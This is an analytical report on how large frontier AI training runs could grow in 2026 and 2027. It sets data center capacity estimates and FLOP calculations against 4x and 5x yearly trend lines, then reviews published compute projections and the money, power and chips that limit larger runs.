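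Epoch AI notes that growth of about 4x a year in a leading developer's total compute roughly matches the trend in training compute. This is weak evidence about individual runs, because it doesn't show how much of the total each run gets. If run lengths level off and utilisation does not improve, a company whose compute grows 4x a year can keep its largest run growing at the same rate only if the run's share stays constant. Raising that share from a tenth to a half would make the run five times larger, which is about one year of growth on the trend. Giving the run all the remaining chips would then at most double it.

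## What the sites could deliver in 2026 and 2027, set against the trend

A site's size in H100-equivalents converts directly into training compute:

training compute = H100e × peak FLOP/s of one H100 × utilisation × seconds

An H100 peaks at 0.99×10^15 FLOP/s in BF16 and 1.98×10^15 in FP8. Colossus 2 had about 1,475,000 H100e at the end of November 2026, and 100 days last 8.64 million seconds. If all its chips worked on one BF16 run at 30% utilisation, they would perform

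1,475,000 × 0.99×10^15 × 0.30 × 8.64×10^6 = 3.8×10^27 FLOP.

At that speed, the site could repeat GPT-4's training in about 13 hours and Grok 4's in 13 days.

### One site for 100 days

The table applies the formula to the five largest sites, using Epoch AI's capacity estimates from late November.

| Site | H100e | BF16 (10^27 FLOP) | FP8 (10^27 FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | 1,475,000 | 3.8 | 7.6 |
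| Abilene | 1,019,000 | 2.6 | 5.2 |
| New Carlisle | 818,000 | 2.1 | 4.2 |
| Prometheus | 770,000 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | 769,000 | 2.0 | 3.9 |

The BF16 column assumes that a chip is half as fast in BF16 as in FP8. This is true of Blackwell and almost exactly true of Trainium2, but Trainium3 is only about a quarter as fast in BF16 as in FP8. If New Carlisle's two newest buildings contain Trainium3, the site's BF16 figure falls from 2.1×10^27 to 2.0×10^27. The FP8 column is slightly too high for every site, because some layers stay in BF16 and the real speedup from FP8 is closer to 1.9 times than 2.

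Changing the other assumptions moves the results by similar amounts. For Colossus 2 in BF16, a 200-day run would give 7.6×10^27 FLOP, and 40% utilisation over 100 days would give 5.0×10^27. Using half the site would give 1.9×10^27. At the 18% utilisation that Reflection AI reported for Beam, the whole site would give 2.3×10^27. The capacity estimate is also uncertain. Epoch AI's usual margin of error is a factor of 1.3, which gives a range of 2.9 to 4.9×10^27 for the original case.

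In December 2025, Lee used more generous assumptions to estimate that Fairwater Atlanta could do around 70 runs of GPT-4's size in the 90 to 100 days that GPT-4's training took. Those runs would total about 1.5×10^27 FLOP. The site then had roughly 370,000 H100e, so the estimate implies a utilisation of nearly 50% in 16-bit arithmetic. At 30%, the site could have done about 43 such runs.

A larger problem is the assumption that one developer uses every chip for one run. After SpaceX's leases, xAI may have only about half a million H100e left at Colossus 1 and 2 together. Those chips would give 1.3×10^27 FLOP in BF16 or 2.6×10^27 in FP8. Abilene, New Carlisle and Prometheus each have a single user, so OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta could in principle devote a whole site to one run. The largest run a single company could easily arrange would therefore probably be at Abilene, even though Colossus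 2 is bigger.

### Where the trend lines stand

The comparison also depends on where the trend line starts. The next table shows growth of 4x and 5x a year from three starting models, extended to early December of 2026 and 2027. Values are in units of 10^27 FLOP.

| Starting point | 4x a year, December 2026 | 5x a year, December 2026 | 4x a year, December 2027 | 5x a year, December 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
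| GPT-4 (March 2023, 2.1×10^25) | 3.6 | 8.4 | 14.6 | 42 |
| Grok-3 (February 2025, 4.6×10^26) | 5.5 | 8.2 | 22 | 41 |
| Grok 4 (July 2025, 5×10^26) | 3.5 | 4.8 | 13.9 | 24 |

The 4x-a-year line is almost the same whether it starts from GPT-4 or Grok 4, because Grok 4 was very close to the 4x line from GPT-4 when xAI released it. The 5x line is more than 40% lower if it starts from Grok 4, because by July 2025 the largest known run was already below the 5x line from GPT-4. Developers would have to grow their runs by more than 5x a year to catch up with that line.

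Grok-3 gives higher trend lines than Grok 4 because xAI released it five months earlier with almost as much compute. Grok-3's compute estimate is also less certain. The tracker *Power & grid demand*, which republishes Epoch AI's model data, lists Grok 4 at the same 5×10^26 FLOP but Grok-3 at about 3.2×10^26. Starting from that lower figure, the lines would reach 3.8×10^27 and 5.6×10^27 FLOP in December 2026. The tracker also lists GPT-4.5 at about 4×10^26 FLOP, six times the figure in Epoch AI's own list of large models. The tracker's figure would put GPT-4.5 above the 4x line at its release.

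The rest of this comparison uses the lines from GPT-4, because they cover the longest period and start from the best-documented model.

On capacity alone, the sites look large enough to keep pace with the trend in December 2026. In 100 days, all of Colossus 2 would produce 3.8×10^27 FLOP in BF16, slightly above the 4x line, or 7.6×10^27 in FP8, slightly below the 5x line. But each run's date in the trend is its model's release date. A developer that started training on the whole site at the end of November would not finish 100 days of training until March 2027, and would then need time for RL and testing.

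The time between the end of training and release varies a lot. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 about a month after reports that it had finished pretraining, while Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4.5 implies a gap of about five months. Assuming a middle value of three months, a model trained for 100 days would be released a little over six months after training starts.

For a release in early December 2026, training would have started in late May and ended around the beginning of September. By Epoch AI's timeline, Colossus 2 had 556,000 H100e until mid-June and 1,112,000 after that, an average of about a million over the run. Even using every chip, xAI could have done only 2.6×10^27 FLOP in BF16, which is below the 4x line, or 5.1×10^27 in FP8, which is between the two lines.

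### How fast the largest site grows

According to Epoch AI, the computing capacity of the largest known site grew 3.3x a year from August 2024, when the first Colossus opened, doubling about every seven months. The fit uses only ten record-holding sites, so errors in individual sites matter. When the researchers randomly varied the sizes and dates in 1,000 simulations, the growth rate ranged from 2.3x at the 5th percentile to 5.1x at the 95th. They describe this range as an illustration of the uncertainty, not a true confidence interval.

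The next record, Colossus 2, is a rough test of the trend line fitted in June 2026. Extended to the end of November, the line reaches about 1.45 million H100e, close to Epoch AI's revised figure of 1.475 million for the site.

The database could still be missing a site larger than any it lists. Epoch AI estimates that it covers 45% of the world's AI computing capacity (interval 30% to 78%), with the best coverage in the United States. However, the researchers look for the largest sites first, and the Chinese sites they have found are far smaller. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia had 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2 in early November, before the Colossus 2 figure was revised upward.

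Power has grown more slowly than computing capacity. Epoch AI reported in September that the record for IT power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, or 2.3x a year. The remaining factor in the growth of computing capacity, about 1.4x a year, comes from chips that do more 8-bit arithmetic per watt.

Neither rate reaches 4x a year by itself. The growth of the largest run is a product:

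growth of the largest run = growth of the largest site × growth in the share of it used × growth in utilisation × growth in duration × gain from shorter number formats

If sites grow 3.3x a year and runs lengthen by 1.4x a year, training compute would grow 4.6x a year, which is within the historical trend. At the ends of Epoch AI's simulated range, it would grow 3.2x or 7.1x. Companies could therefore keep up with the trend without giving a growing share of their biggest site to one run, but only if runs keep getting longer. If Epoch AI's estimate is right, runs would reach the limit of roughly nine months in 2027 and stop lengthening.

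Once runs stop getting longer, the other factors have to supply 1.2x a year for growth of 4x, or 1.5x a year for growth of 5x. One-time gains could cover this for a while:

- A full doubling from a switch to FP8 would last 3.6 years at 4x or 1.7 years at 5x.
- A company whose runs still take 100 days could extend them to 8.6 months. That gain of 2.6x would last about five years at 4x or 2.3 years at 5x.

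Epoch AI's researchers believe most frontier runs already use 8-bit numbers. If so, the FP8 column gives the right size for a run in 2026, but switching to FP8 adds no further growth.

### The pause in 2027

The calculation above assumes that sites keep growing 3.3x a year, which is unlikely in 2027. In June 2026, Epoch AI expected no site with meaningfully more capacity than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. It expected growth to return to the trend around the end of that year, when QTS Cedar Rapids and Meta's Hyperion were due.

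Later changes to the projections have made the pause longer. Google's Goodnight, due in October 2027, would be only about 10% larger than Colossus 2 with its third building, while the fitted line reaches almost 4 million H100e by then. The projection for Cedar Rapids has also shrunk. In July, Epoch AI's *QTS Cedar Rapids* projected 3.5 million H100e, all from Rubin chips, and a later update raised this to 3.67 million. In October, Epoch AI cut the figure to 2.25 million and changed the expected hardware to 197,000 Rubin chips and 202,000 of the older B300s.

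Cedar Rapids is also starting late. In June, Epoch AI expected a first phase of almost a million H100e to open in mid-November 2026. On 23 October, it saw three buildings that looked finished from outside and had their cooling installed. Many cars and trucks were still parked beside them, which Epoch AI took as a sign that crews were still testing the equipment, so it counted none of the buildings as operational. Three more buildings had complete shells. Epoch AI normally allows 150 days between a finished roof and first operation, so those could start around late March 2027 if they have power and cooling by then.

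Power for the whole site is less certain. A QTS shell company asked the utility for 616 MW, which matches Epoch AI's estimate for the first phase, but both phases together would need more than twice that. At the usual overhead factor of 1.4, 616 MW supports about 440 MW of IT power, close to what 202,000 B300s would draw. The B300s therefore probably make up the first phase, which would have about half a million H100e.

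The next table compares the sites that could hold the record by January 2028, again assuming 100 days at 30% utilisation. The date for Cedar Rapids comes from the June projection and may have changed since. The BF16 figures for Goodnight and Cedar Rapids account for the chips Epoch AI expects there. Hyperion's figure assumes the site will contain only Rubin chips, which is plausible given its computing capacity per watt.

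| Site | Expected date | H100e | BF16 (10^27 FLOP) | FP8 (10^27 FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | February 2027 | 1.82 million | 4.7 | 9.4 |
| Goodnight | October 2027 | 2.0 million | 2.7 | 10.3 |
| QTS Cedar Rapids | November 2027 | 2.25 million | 3.3 | 11.5 |
| Hyperion | January 2028 | 4.14 million | 4.9 | 21.3 |

For a developer that trains in BF16, the pause would be almost complete. A Rubin chip is 3.5 times as fast as a B300 in FP8 but only 1.6 times as fast in BF16, so Goodnight and Cedar Rapids would both have less 16-bit capacity than Colossus 2, and even Hyperion would hardly exceed it. The October cut to Cedar Rapids also looks less serious in BF16. It removed 39% of the site's 8-bit capacity, but if the earlier plan consisted only of the 325,000 Rubin chips in Epoch AI's log, the 16-bit capacity stayed almost the same.

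Epoch AI's entry for Hyperion lists 4.14 million H100e, while its dashboard lists 3.7 million for the same month. At the lower figure, the site would deliver 19×10^27 FLOP over 100 days in FP8. Halving that to estimate BF16 output, which works for Blackwell chips, gives 9.5×10^27 FLOP, but this is about twice what Rubin chips would deliver in BF16.

A delay at another site accounts for much of the pause. When Epoch AI still expected Microsoft to complete Fairwater Wisconsin in 2027, Lee estimated that the site could do more than 225 runs of GPT-4's size each month by the end of that year. That would be about 15×10^27 FLOP in 100 days, roughly the 4x line for December 2027. Epoch AI now projects that the site will have only about 0.89 million H100e by then, a fifth of its planned capacity.

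Projections can also rise, as the one for Colossus 2 did by a third in the November revision. Epoch AI's projection for the site does not include two buildings, Gun Range and Spam. If SpaceX completed both in early 2027 and reached its planned total of about 3 million H100e, there would be no pause measured in FP8, because the fitted line does not reach 3 million until July.

### The largest site against the lines by release date

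The table below combines the growth of the sites with the delay before release. Each row assumes that the largest site spends 100 days on one training run at 30% utilisation and that the developer releases the model three months later. Compute is in units of 10^27 FLOP.

| Training starts | Release | Site | BF16 | FP8 | 4x line | 5x line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late May 2026 | December 2026 | Colossus 2 | 2.6 | 5.1 | 3.6 | 8.4 |
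| Late November 2026 | June 2027 | Colossus 2 | 3.8 | 7.6 | 7.3 | 19 |
| Late May 2027 | December 2027 | Colossus 2 | 4.7 | 9.4 | 14.6 | 42 |
| January 2028 | July 2028 | Hyperion | 4.9 | 21 | 34 | 110 |

In FP8, a training run using all of the largest site could keep up with the 4x line until about June 2027. By December it would be a third below the line, and Hyperion would keep the gap from widening but would not close it. The same run in BF16 is below the 4x line in every row, and no row reaches the 5x line in either format.

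The release delay has a large effect on these results. Growth of 4x a year multiplies compute by 1.12 each month, so shortening the delay from three months to one would lower the bar by about a fifth, and lengthening it to five would raise the bar by about a quarter.

### What would close the gap by December 2027

A developer can make up the difference with a longer run or more sites. To release a model in early December 2027, it would have to finish the main run by about the start of September, before Goodnight, Hyperion or the complete Cedar Rapids site is due. The combinations in this table therefore use sites that should be open by March 2027. "Three sites" means OpenAI's confirmed or likely sites at Abilene, Fairwater Atlanta and Fairwater Wisconsin, which together would have 2.68 million H100e.

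| Run at 30% utilisation | Compute (10^27 FLOP) | Share of the 4x line | Share of the 5x line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, BF16, 100 days | 4.7 | 32% | 11% |
| Colossus 2, FP8, 100 days | 9.4 | 64% | 22% |
| Abilene, FP8, 200 days | 10.5 | 72% | 25% |
| Three sites, FP8, 100 days | 13.7 | 94% | 33% |
| Colossus 2, FP8, 200 days | 18.7 | 128% | 45% |
| Three sites, FP8, 200 days | 27.5 | 189% | 66% |

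Growth of 4x a year is therefore possible through 2027, but only if a developer uses FP8 and either trains for about five months on all of Colossus 2 or spreads the run over several sites. Using all of Colossus 2 would require SpaceX to take back the chips it rents out. A run over several sites would involve training across distant campuses, which developers have demonstrated only below frontier scale, according to Epoch AI.

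Some trend-based forecasts implicitly rely on training runs that span several sites. In November 2025, Epoch AI calculated that the largest run in two years could use around 2.5 million H100e if training compute kept growing at its usual rate. Hyperion would be the first single site on Epoch's current list to have that much, though OpenAI's three likely sites together would have it sooner.

The 5x line is much harder to reach. If OpenAI used all three sites from mid-December 2026 until September 2027, close to the limit of nine months, it would perform about 34×10^27 FLOP at 30% utilisation, short of the 42×10^27 required. At 40%, it would reach 46×10^27. Training in FP4 would be another way to reach the line, because a B200 calculates about 1.5 times as fast in FP4 as in FP8, but no developer has published an FP4 run even a hundredth of this size. Starting the 5x line from Grok 4 lowers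 the target to 24×10^27, which the three sites could reach in under 200 days in FP8.

All of these combinations assume that the run uses every chip at the sites involved, whereas GPT-4.5 probably used at most half of OpenAI's chips. Training on half the chips at the three sites for 200 days in FP8 would give 13.7×10^27 FLOP, just under the 4x line. That would require OpenAI to reserve about 1.3 million H100e from February to September, three quarters as many as it had for all purposes at the end of 2025.

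## Published projections of the largest training runs

If a developer used all of the largest known site for 100 days, it could release a model trained with roughly 5 to 9×10^27 FLOP in December 2027, depending on the number format. Published projections for 2026 and 2027 vary far more, from about 10^27 to 2×10^29 FLOP. Some forecasters estimated what would be physically possible and others what a company would actually do, and they counted different parts of the work as the training run.

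### What electricity and chips would allow

In 2024, Epoch AI examined whether training compute could keep growing 4x a year until 2030. It concluded that runs of 2×10^29 FLOP, about 10,000 times GPT-4's, would probably be feasible by then if companies were willing to spend hundreds of billions of dollars. It estimated how large a run would be possible given limits on electricity, chip production, training data, and the delays as signals pass through a model's layers, and found that electricity was the tightest constraint. A single campus of 1 to 5 GW could support a run of between 1×10^28 and 3×10^29 FLOP, and a network of widely separated data centers could support up to 2×10^30.

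The power estimate started from Llama 3.1 405B, which took 4×10^25 FLOP to train on a cluster that needed 27 MW. A run of 2×10^29 FLOP is 5,000 times larger. But the researchers expected that by 2030 chips would do four times as much arithmetic per watt, 8-bit training would double the speed, and runs would last three times as long. Together these changes cut the power needed from 5,000 times that of the Llama cluster to about 200 times, or roughly 6 GW.

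The study's path is close to the 4x line from GPT-4, which the largest known run still matched in July 2025. Campuses at the lower end of the 1 to 5 GW range already exist. But two of the three efficiency gains are running out early. Most frontier developers probably train in 8-bit formats already, and Epoch AI now expects run lengths to reach their limit around 2027. Growth in the last years before 2030 would therefore require more added power than the study's six-year average suggests.

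Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, estimated that the United States could reach the same 2×10^29 FLOP by the end of 2027 if the government pooled the private sector's chips. They calculated this in two ways. The first assumed spending of $244 billion a year for three years, or 0.8% of GDP, the Apollo program's share at its peak. That would buy enough hardware for 1.2×10^29 FLOP in 100 days. The second extrapolated the growth of Nvidia's American sales and arrived at 27 million H100e. They estimated that those chips would perform about 3×10^29 FLOP, but at the 40% utilisation and 8-bit speed of their first calculation, the total would be 1.8×10^29.

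That many chips may well exist by then. The five leading developers together had 6.1 million H100e at the end of 2025. To reach 27 million two years later, their total would have to grow 2.1x a year, half as fast as it grew in 2025. But Berg and Ho's power estimate of 7.4 GW looks too low. It implies about 3,600 H100e per megawatt, whereas Abilene has 1,240 and the planned Rubin buildings next door would have about 2,200. With Rubin chips, the project would need around 12 GW of IT power.

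Berg and Ho did not predict that such a project would happen, and none appears to exist so far. They warned that its training run would be about 500 times larger than any before it, and that engineers would need time for test runs at intermediate sizes.

### The training budget of one company

Romeo Dean's April 2025 compute forecast for AI 2027 follows a fictional leading company. The company's first model finishes training in May 2025 with 1×10^27 FLOP, and the next in February 2026 with 4×10^27. A third, Agent-2, trains from April 2026 to March 2027 and uses 2×10^28. Two further rounds of training add 1×10^28 each by December 2027.

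Dean derived these figures by multiplying the world's stock of AI chips by the company's share of it and by the part of that share used for training. For Agent-2:

38 million H100e × 14% × 36% = 1.9 million H100e

In 16-bit arithmetic at 30% utilisation, those chips would perform 1.8×10^28 FLOP in a year, which is close to Dean's figure.

The 2×10^28 FLOP therefore covers all the company's training over about a year, including RL. In Dean's breakdown for 2026, pretraining gets 40% of training compute, which would be about 8×10^27 FLOP for Agent-2. He expected no large pretraining runs in 2027, because the company would use nearly all its training compute for RL and similar methods on the model it had already pretrained.

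Dean's forecast of the company's total hardware has held up well so far. He projected an average of 1 million H100e in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had 386,000 at the start of the year and 1.74 million at the end, which implies an average of about 0.9 million if growth was steady. Dean projected an average of 4 million for 2026. If OpenAI's capacity triples during the year, the average will be a little over 3 million.

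No known training run has been as large as Dean projected. His figure for May 2025 was twice the compute of the largest known run, which trained Grok 4, released two months later. Dean may have assigned too much of the fictional company's compute to training. He assumed 36–40%, whereas final training runs of released models took about 7% of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024. Some of the difference could be training runs for models that OpenAI never released. If a final run received 7% of the fictional company's compute instead of 36%, Agent-2 would take about 3.5×10^27 FLOP, almost exactly the 4x line's value for December 2026.

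Dean's growth rate also includes a temporary factor, the leading company's rising share of the world's compute. Dean projects that the company's compute will grow 3.4x a year because the world's stock will grow 2.25x and the company's share will grow 1.5x. The world's stock has grown faster, at about 3.3x a year since 2022. But the company's share cannot keep growing indefinitely, and Epoch AI expects that within a few years the leading developers may hold so much of the world's compute that their growth depends more directly on total chip production.

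### Estimates from hardware and prices

In mid-2026, an analyst on an internet forum published estimates for the largest models of each year up to 2031. The analyst inferred them from chip specifications, data center plans and the prices of existing models, and no developer has confirmed them. The estimates cover only pretraining and assume three months at 40% utilisation in 8-bit arithmetic. The last column is calculated from the estimates.

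| Year of model | Hardware used for pretraining | Pretraining compute (10^27 FLOP) | Growth on previous year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 200,000 H100s or 300,000 Trainium2s (300 MW) | 1.3 | |
| 2027 | 1 GW of Blackwell | 6 | 4.6x |
| 2028 | 3 GW of Blackwell | 20 | 3.3x |
| 2029 | 5 GW of Rubin | 80 | 4.0x |
| 2030 | 7 GW of Rubin | 100 | 1.3x |
| 2031 | 11 GW of Feynman, Rubin's successor | 220 | 2.2x |

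Growth averages 3.9x a year from 2026 to 2028 and 2.2x a year from 2028 to 2031, with the slowdown mainly after 2029. The analyst expects a leading company's total power to rise from 10 GW at the end of 2027 to 40 GW at the end of 2030, or only about 1.6x a year, and assumes that the company uses between a quarter and a third of this power for pretraining. The 2030 model also does not benefit from a new generation of chips.

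Until 2028, the estimates are 25–40% below a line that starts at GPT-4 and grows 4x a year. By 2031, they are about 90% below it. Part of the growth from 2023 to 2026 comes from a change in number format, because the analyst's 2023 starting point, GPT-4, is in 16-bit arithmetic and the 2026 figure is in 8-bit. Growth between the two is 4.0x a year in raw FLOP but 3.1x a year in 16-bit equivalents.

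The available hardware makes the figure for 2026 plausible. New Carlisle had about 720,000 Trainium2 chips by late December 2025, more than twice as many as the estimate requires. The analyst thinks Anthropic probably trained Claude Mythos 5, one of its 2026 models, at this scale, and that OpenAI may have done the same with GPT-5.5. The two buildings then open at Abilene could have performed 1.6×10^27 FLOP in three months at 40% utilisation, so a GPT-5.5 run of this size would have needed about four fifths of their chips while the site was also serving customers. At 30% utilisation, even all the chips would not quite have been enough.

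Prices provide a weaker check, partly because they include profit margins, which can change from one model to the next. Anthropic charges twice as much per input token for Mythos 5 as for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6, which the analyst takes as consistent with at most twice as many active parameters. If developers increase parameters and data in proportion, doubling the parameters quadruples the compute, so Mythos 5 would have taken up to four times as much pretraining compute as Claude Opus 4, the analyst's baseline. Epoch AI's speculative estimate for Opus 4 is between 5×10^25 and 2×10^26 FLOP, which would put Mythos 5 at no more than 8×10^26, well below 1.3×10^27. The two estimates can be reconciled only if Epoch AI's figure is too low or Mythos 5 grew by more than the analyst assumes.

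### Forecasts of single models and thresholds

In September 2025, Epoch AI forecast that GPT-6 would probably take more training compute than GPT-4.5. It argued that RL would soon require larger runs and pointed to the new hardware due at Abilene and elsewhere. OpenAI has since released GPT-6 models, but there is still no published compute figure for them.

The forecast is probably correct, because it set a low threshold. Estimates of GPT-4.5's training compute range up to about 4×10^26 FLOP. Abilene's first two buildings could have performed that much computation in about two months, using 16-bit arithmetic at 30% utilisation, and OpenAI had several times as much hardware in total. But a correct forecast for GPT-6 would be weak evidence about the trend, because the 4x line is now about nine times higher than even the top estimate for GPT-4.5.

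Josh You expects no new pretraining run of 10^27 FLOP before 2027, which conflicts with the forum analyst's estimate for 2026. The Transformer article that quoted him also gives one reason that runs might lag behind the hardware. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, said that a company wants to be sure its algorithms are right before it commits to a large run, and that this takes many smaller experiments.

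The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) asks forecasters whether anyone will train a model with at least 10^27 FLOP before 1 June 2027, as judged by the model's publication date. Forecasters give separate probabilities for American and other developers, so the two need not add up to 100%. The organisers will rely first on the developer's own statement and otherwise on Epoch AI's estimate, even if Epoch AI considers it speculative. If Epoch AI stops publishing estimates, they will consult other experts.

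The RAND Forecasting Initiative's latest available consensus probabilities, from 27 January 2026, were 86% for an American developer and 56% for a developer elsewhere, according to its *Forecasted Questions* page. The initiative had reported 81% and 55% six weeks earlier. Both sets of probabilities predate most of the capacity now at Abilene and Colossus 2.

The United States has more than enough hardware for a training run of 10^27 FLOP. The whole Abilene cluster could complete one in 38 days, using 16-bit arithmetic at 30% utilisation. Disclosure is the bigger obstacle, since the highest estimate Epoch AI has published, for Grok 4, is half that amount. A developer could pass 10^27 FLOP without anyone outside the company being able to confirm it. The 86% probability therefore depends on both the chance that such a run happens and the chance that evidence of it becomes public.

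The 56% for other countries seems high. Huawei's site at Horinger, with roughly 78,000 H100e, would need about 250 days to perform 10^27 FLOP even in 8-bit arithmetic. A Chinese developer could combine several sites or rent chips abroad, but no published estimate for a Chinese model comes near the threshold.

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (spring 2025) projects about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and 235 by the start of 2030. For 2027, its conservative scenario has 10 and its aggressive scenario has 80. The researchers first projected the largest training run, assuming growth of 4.6x a year, and then assumed that the compute of other models would be distributed below it roughly as it had been since 2010. They counted each pretrained model once, regardless of later versions. Their first scenarios implied an unreasonable demand for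 electricity in 2030, so they reduced the assumed spending. The middle scenario still includes a cluster costing $200 billion in that year.

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects 45 to 148 models above 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2028. Epoch AI's middle projection, interpolated to the same date, is about 118.

These projected counts cannot be checked yet. Epoch AI's published estimates put Grok-3, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4 above 10^26 FLOP, though the range for Claude Opus 4 extends below that threshold. That is far fewer than 30, but most recent closed models have no published estimate. The counts are also a poor test of whether the largest training runs are still growing, since dozens of models at 2×10^26 FLOP would confirm the projections even if the largest run had stopped growing.

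Developers have not published projections of their training runs in FLOP. They announce chips, gigawatts and spending, and SemiAnalysis's public forecasts also cover chips, power and costs. The nearest equivalent is Meta's plan to have about a million chips at Prometheus work in lockstep. If these were all as fast as B300s, they could perform 6.5×10^27 FLOP in 100 days in 16-bit arithmetic at 30% utilisation, or twice that in 8-bit. Meta has not said that it will use them for one run of that length.

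### Why the figures differ

The table lists the projections with their record up to early December 2026.

| Projection | Date | What it estimates | Figure | Record so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, scaling to 2030 | 2024 | Largest feasible run | 2×10^29 FLOP by 2030; the 4x path gives 3.6×10^27 in December 2026 | On the path until July 2025, unknown since |
| AI 2027 | April 2025 | A leading company's training over about a year, in a scenario | 2×10^28 FLOP by March 2027 | Hardware total close, no known run of this size |
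| *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* | April 2025 | Number of models above 10^26 FLOP | 45–148 by the end of 2028 | Not yet due |
| Epoch AI, model counts | May 2025 | Number of notable models above 10^26 FLOP | About 30 by the start of 2027 | Two or three with published estimates |
| Berg and Ho | July 2025 | Feasible run if the US government pooled chips | 2×10^29 FLOP by the end of 2027 | No such project |
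| Josh You, in Transformer | 2025 | Expected date of a new pretraining run | None of 10^27 FLOP before 2027 | No known exception |
| Epoch AI, GPT-6 | September 2025 | Final training of one model | More than GPT-4.5 | Probably correct, unconfirmed |
| RAND Forecasting Initiative | January 2026 | Probability of a model with 10^27 FLOP by the end of May 2027 | 86% American, 56% other | Open |
| Forum analyst | Mid-2026 | Pretraining of the year's largest model | 1.3×10^27 FLOP in 2026, 6×10^27 in 2027 | Unconfirmed |

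Three of these include enough hardware detail to compare their 2027 figures directly. The next table shows each figure recalculated from its stated inputs, in both number formats.

| | Forum analyst, 2027 model | AI 2027's Agent-2 | National project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips (H100e) | 1.0 million | 1.9 million | 27 million |
| Duration | 3 months | about 12 months | 100 days |
| Utilisation | 40% | 30% | 40% |
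| 16-bit result (10^27 FLOP) | 3 | 18 | 92 |
| 8-bit result (10^27 FLOP) | 6 | 36 | 185 |

Agent-2's training compute is about six times the forum analyst's estimate when both are counted in the same number format, mostly because it covers a year of training instead of three months. The company in the scenario uses only about twice as many chips. The published figures, 2×10^28 and 6×10^27, show a gap about half as large because Dean counted in 16-bit arithmetic and the analyst in 8-bit. The national project differs from the analyst's estimate almost entirely in its number of chips.

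The larger projections also assume that a run can span more than one site. No site in 2026 has the 1.9 million H100e that Agent-2 needs, and Dean expected the leading company to split its largest runs across two or three data centers. The forum analyst's 2028 model would use 3 GW, more than Epoch AI projects for any single site that year. Epoch AI's 10 GW design suggests such a run is possible in principle. Berg and Ho considered a single location only because it is the hardest case for power supply, and their compute figure does not depend on using one site.

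## Money, power, chips and safety pauses as limits on larger runs

Larger sites and multi-site training runs take money, electricity and chips, and the developer has to be willing to start the run. In the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each held back some training for safety reasons, and Texas stopped approving grid connections for data centers.

### What sites and runs cost

In November 2025, Epoch AI estimated the typical capital cost of a site at $44 billion per gigawatt of server power. Computing hardware accounts for $30 billion of this, and buildings, cooling, electrical equipment, labour and land account for the other $14 billion. A gigawatt of servers needs almost 1.5 GW of facility power, so the cost per gigawatt of facility power is about $30 billion.

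Later figures for individual sites are similar. Epoch AI's current estimate for Abilene is $31.2 billion, or about $27 billion per gigawatt of facility power. In mid-2026, Epoch AI estimated $35 billion for New Carlisle, which then had about 1.1 GW. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said that a gigawatt can cost as much as $50 billion, according to The Information. If he meant a gigawatt of server power rather than facility power, his figure is roughly consistent with Epoch AI's.

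A single run costs much less than the site, because the chips stay in use for years. If training compute grows 4x a year from GPT-4, a run would cost about $3.4 billion for a model released in December 2026 and $14 billion for one released a year later, assuming $2 per H100e-hour, 8-bit arithmetic and 30% utilisation. OpenAI expects to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, so it could afford either. But chips improve by only about 1.5x a year per dollar, so the cost of keeping up this growth rises 2.7-fold annually. It would reach about $37 billion for a release in December 2028 and almost $100 billion for one in December 2029.

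### Who pays for the sites

Much of the money comes from Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle. Their capital expenditure (capex), the cash they spend on buildings and equipment, grew about 70% a year from spring 2023 to early 2026. Their operating cash flow, the cash their businesses generate before any investment, grew only 23% a year. Epoch AI extended both trends and found that combined capex would overtake operating cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. On the same trends, Oracle's capex had already overtaken its cash flow by mid-2026 and Amazon's was about to. Alphabet would follow in early 2027, Meta in the third quarter of 2027 and Microsoft in the third quarter of 2028.

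Beyond that point, a company can keep building only by drawing on savings, borrowing or selling shares. The Decoder reports that Alphabet has raised $85 billion by selling shares and that Amazon has sold bonds. Amazon's free cash flow, which is operating cash flow minus capex, fell from about $26 billion to $1.2 billion in the year to the first quarter of 2026, according to The Next Web (2026). All five companies remain profitable, partly because accounting rules spread the cost of equipment over its useful life.

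Financial analysts expect spending to level off. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* shows $777 billion in 2026 and about $1.1 trillion in 2027, then almost no growth through 2030. Such forecasts can change quickly. The consensus for 2026 rose from $485 billion to $730 billion between January and July. If spending did stop growing, the computing capacity bought each year would grow only as fast as chips improve.

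Anthropic has far less cash than the hyperscalers and relies on other companies' credit. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind an expansion that Anthropic announced in November 2025, when its annualised revenue was under $9 billion. About $34.5 billion of that debt pays for more than 1 GW of TPUs, and another $15.2 billion for five data center projects with 1.43 GW of IT power, including Lake Mariner.

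The AI XPV Platform borrows to buy the TPUs, leases them to Anthropic for five years and repays the lenders from Anthropic's payments. If Anthropic defaults, Broadcom can take over the lease or have the chips sold, and it covers most of any remaining loss on $30 billion of the debt. Lenders accepted 5.75% interest on $24 billion of this guaranteed debt but wanted 8.5% on the $4.5 billion without a guarantee. On $24 billion, the difference is $660 million a year. The guarantee accounts for only part of that difference, because the guaranteed lenders also get their money back first.

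The data centers are financed in a similar way. Developers borrow to build them, the cloud company Fluidstack rents the finished buildings and supplies them to Anthropic, and Google covers part of the lenders' losses if Fluidstack stops paying. Even with Google's backing, Lake Mariner's $3.2 billion of debt carries 7.75% interest, which suggests that lenders see real risk in the project.

Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the leading developers' growth. Anthropic's case supports this for a developer with fast-growing revenue and rich suppliers, but lenders have not yet been through a downturn. If demand for AI fell, Anthropic might be unable to pay just as used TPUs lost their value, and Broadcom and Google could face claims on several deals at once.

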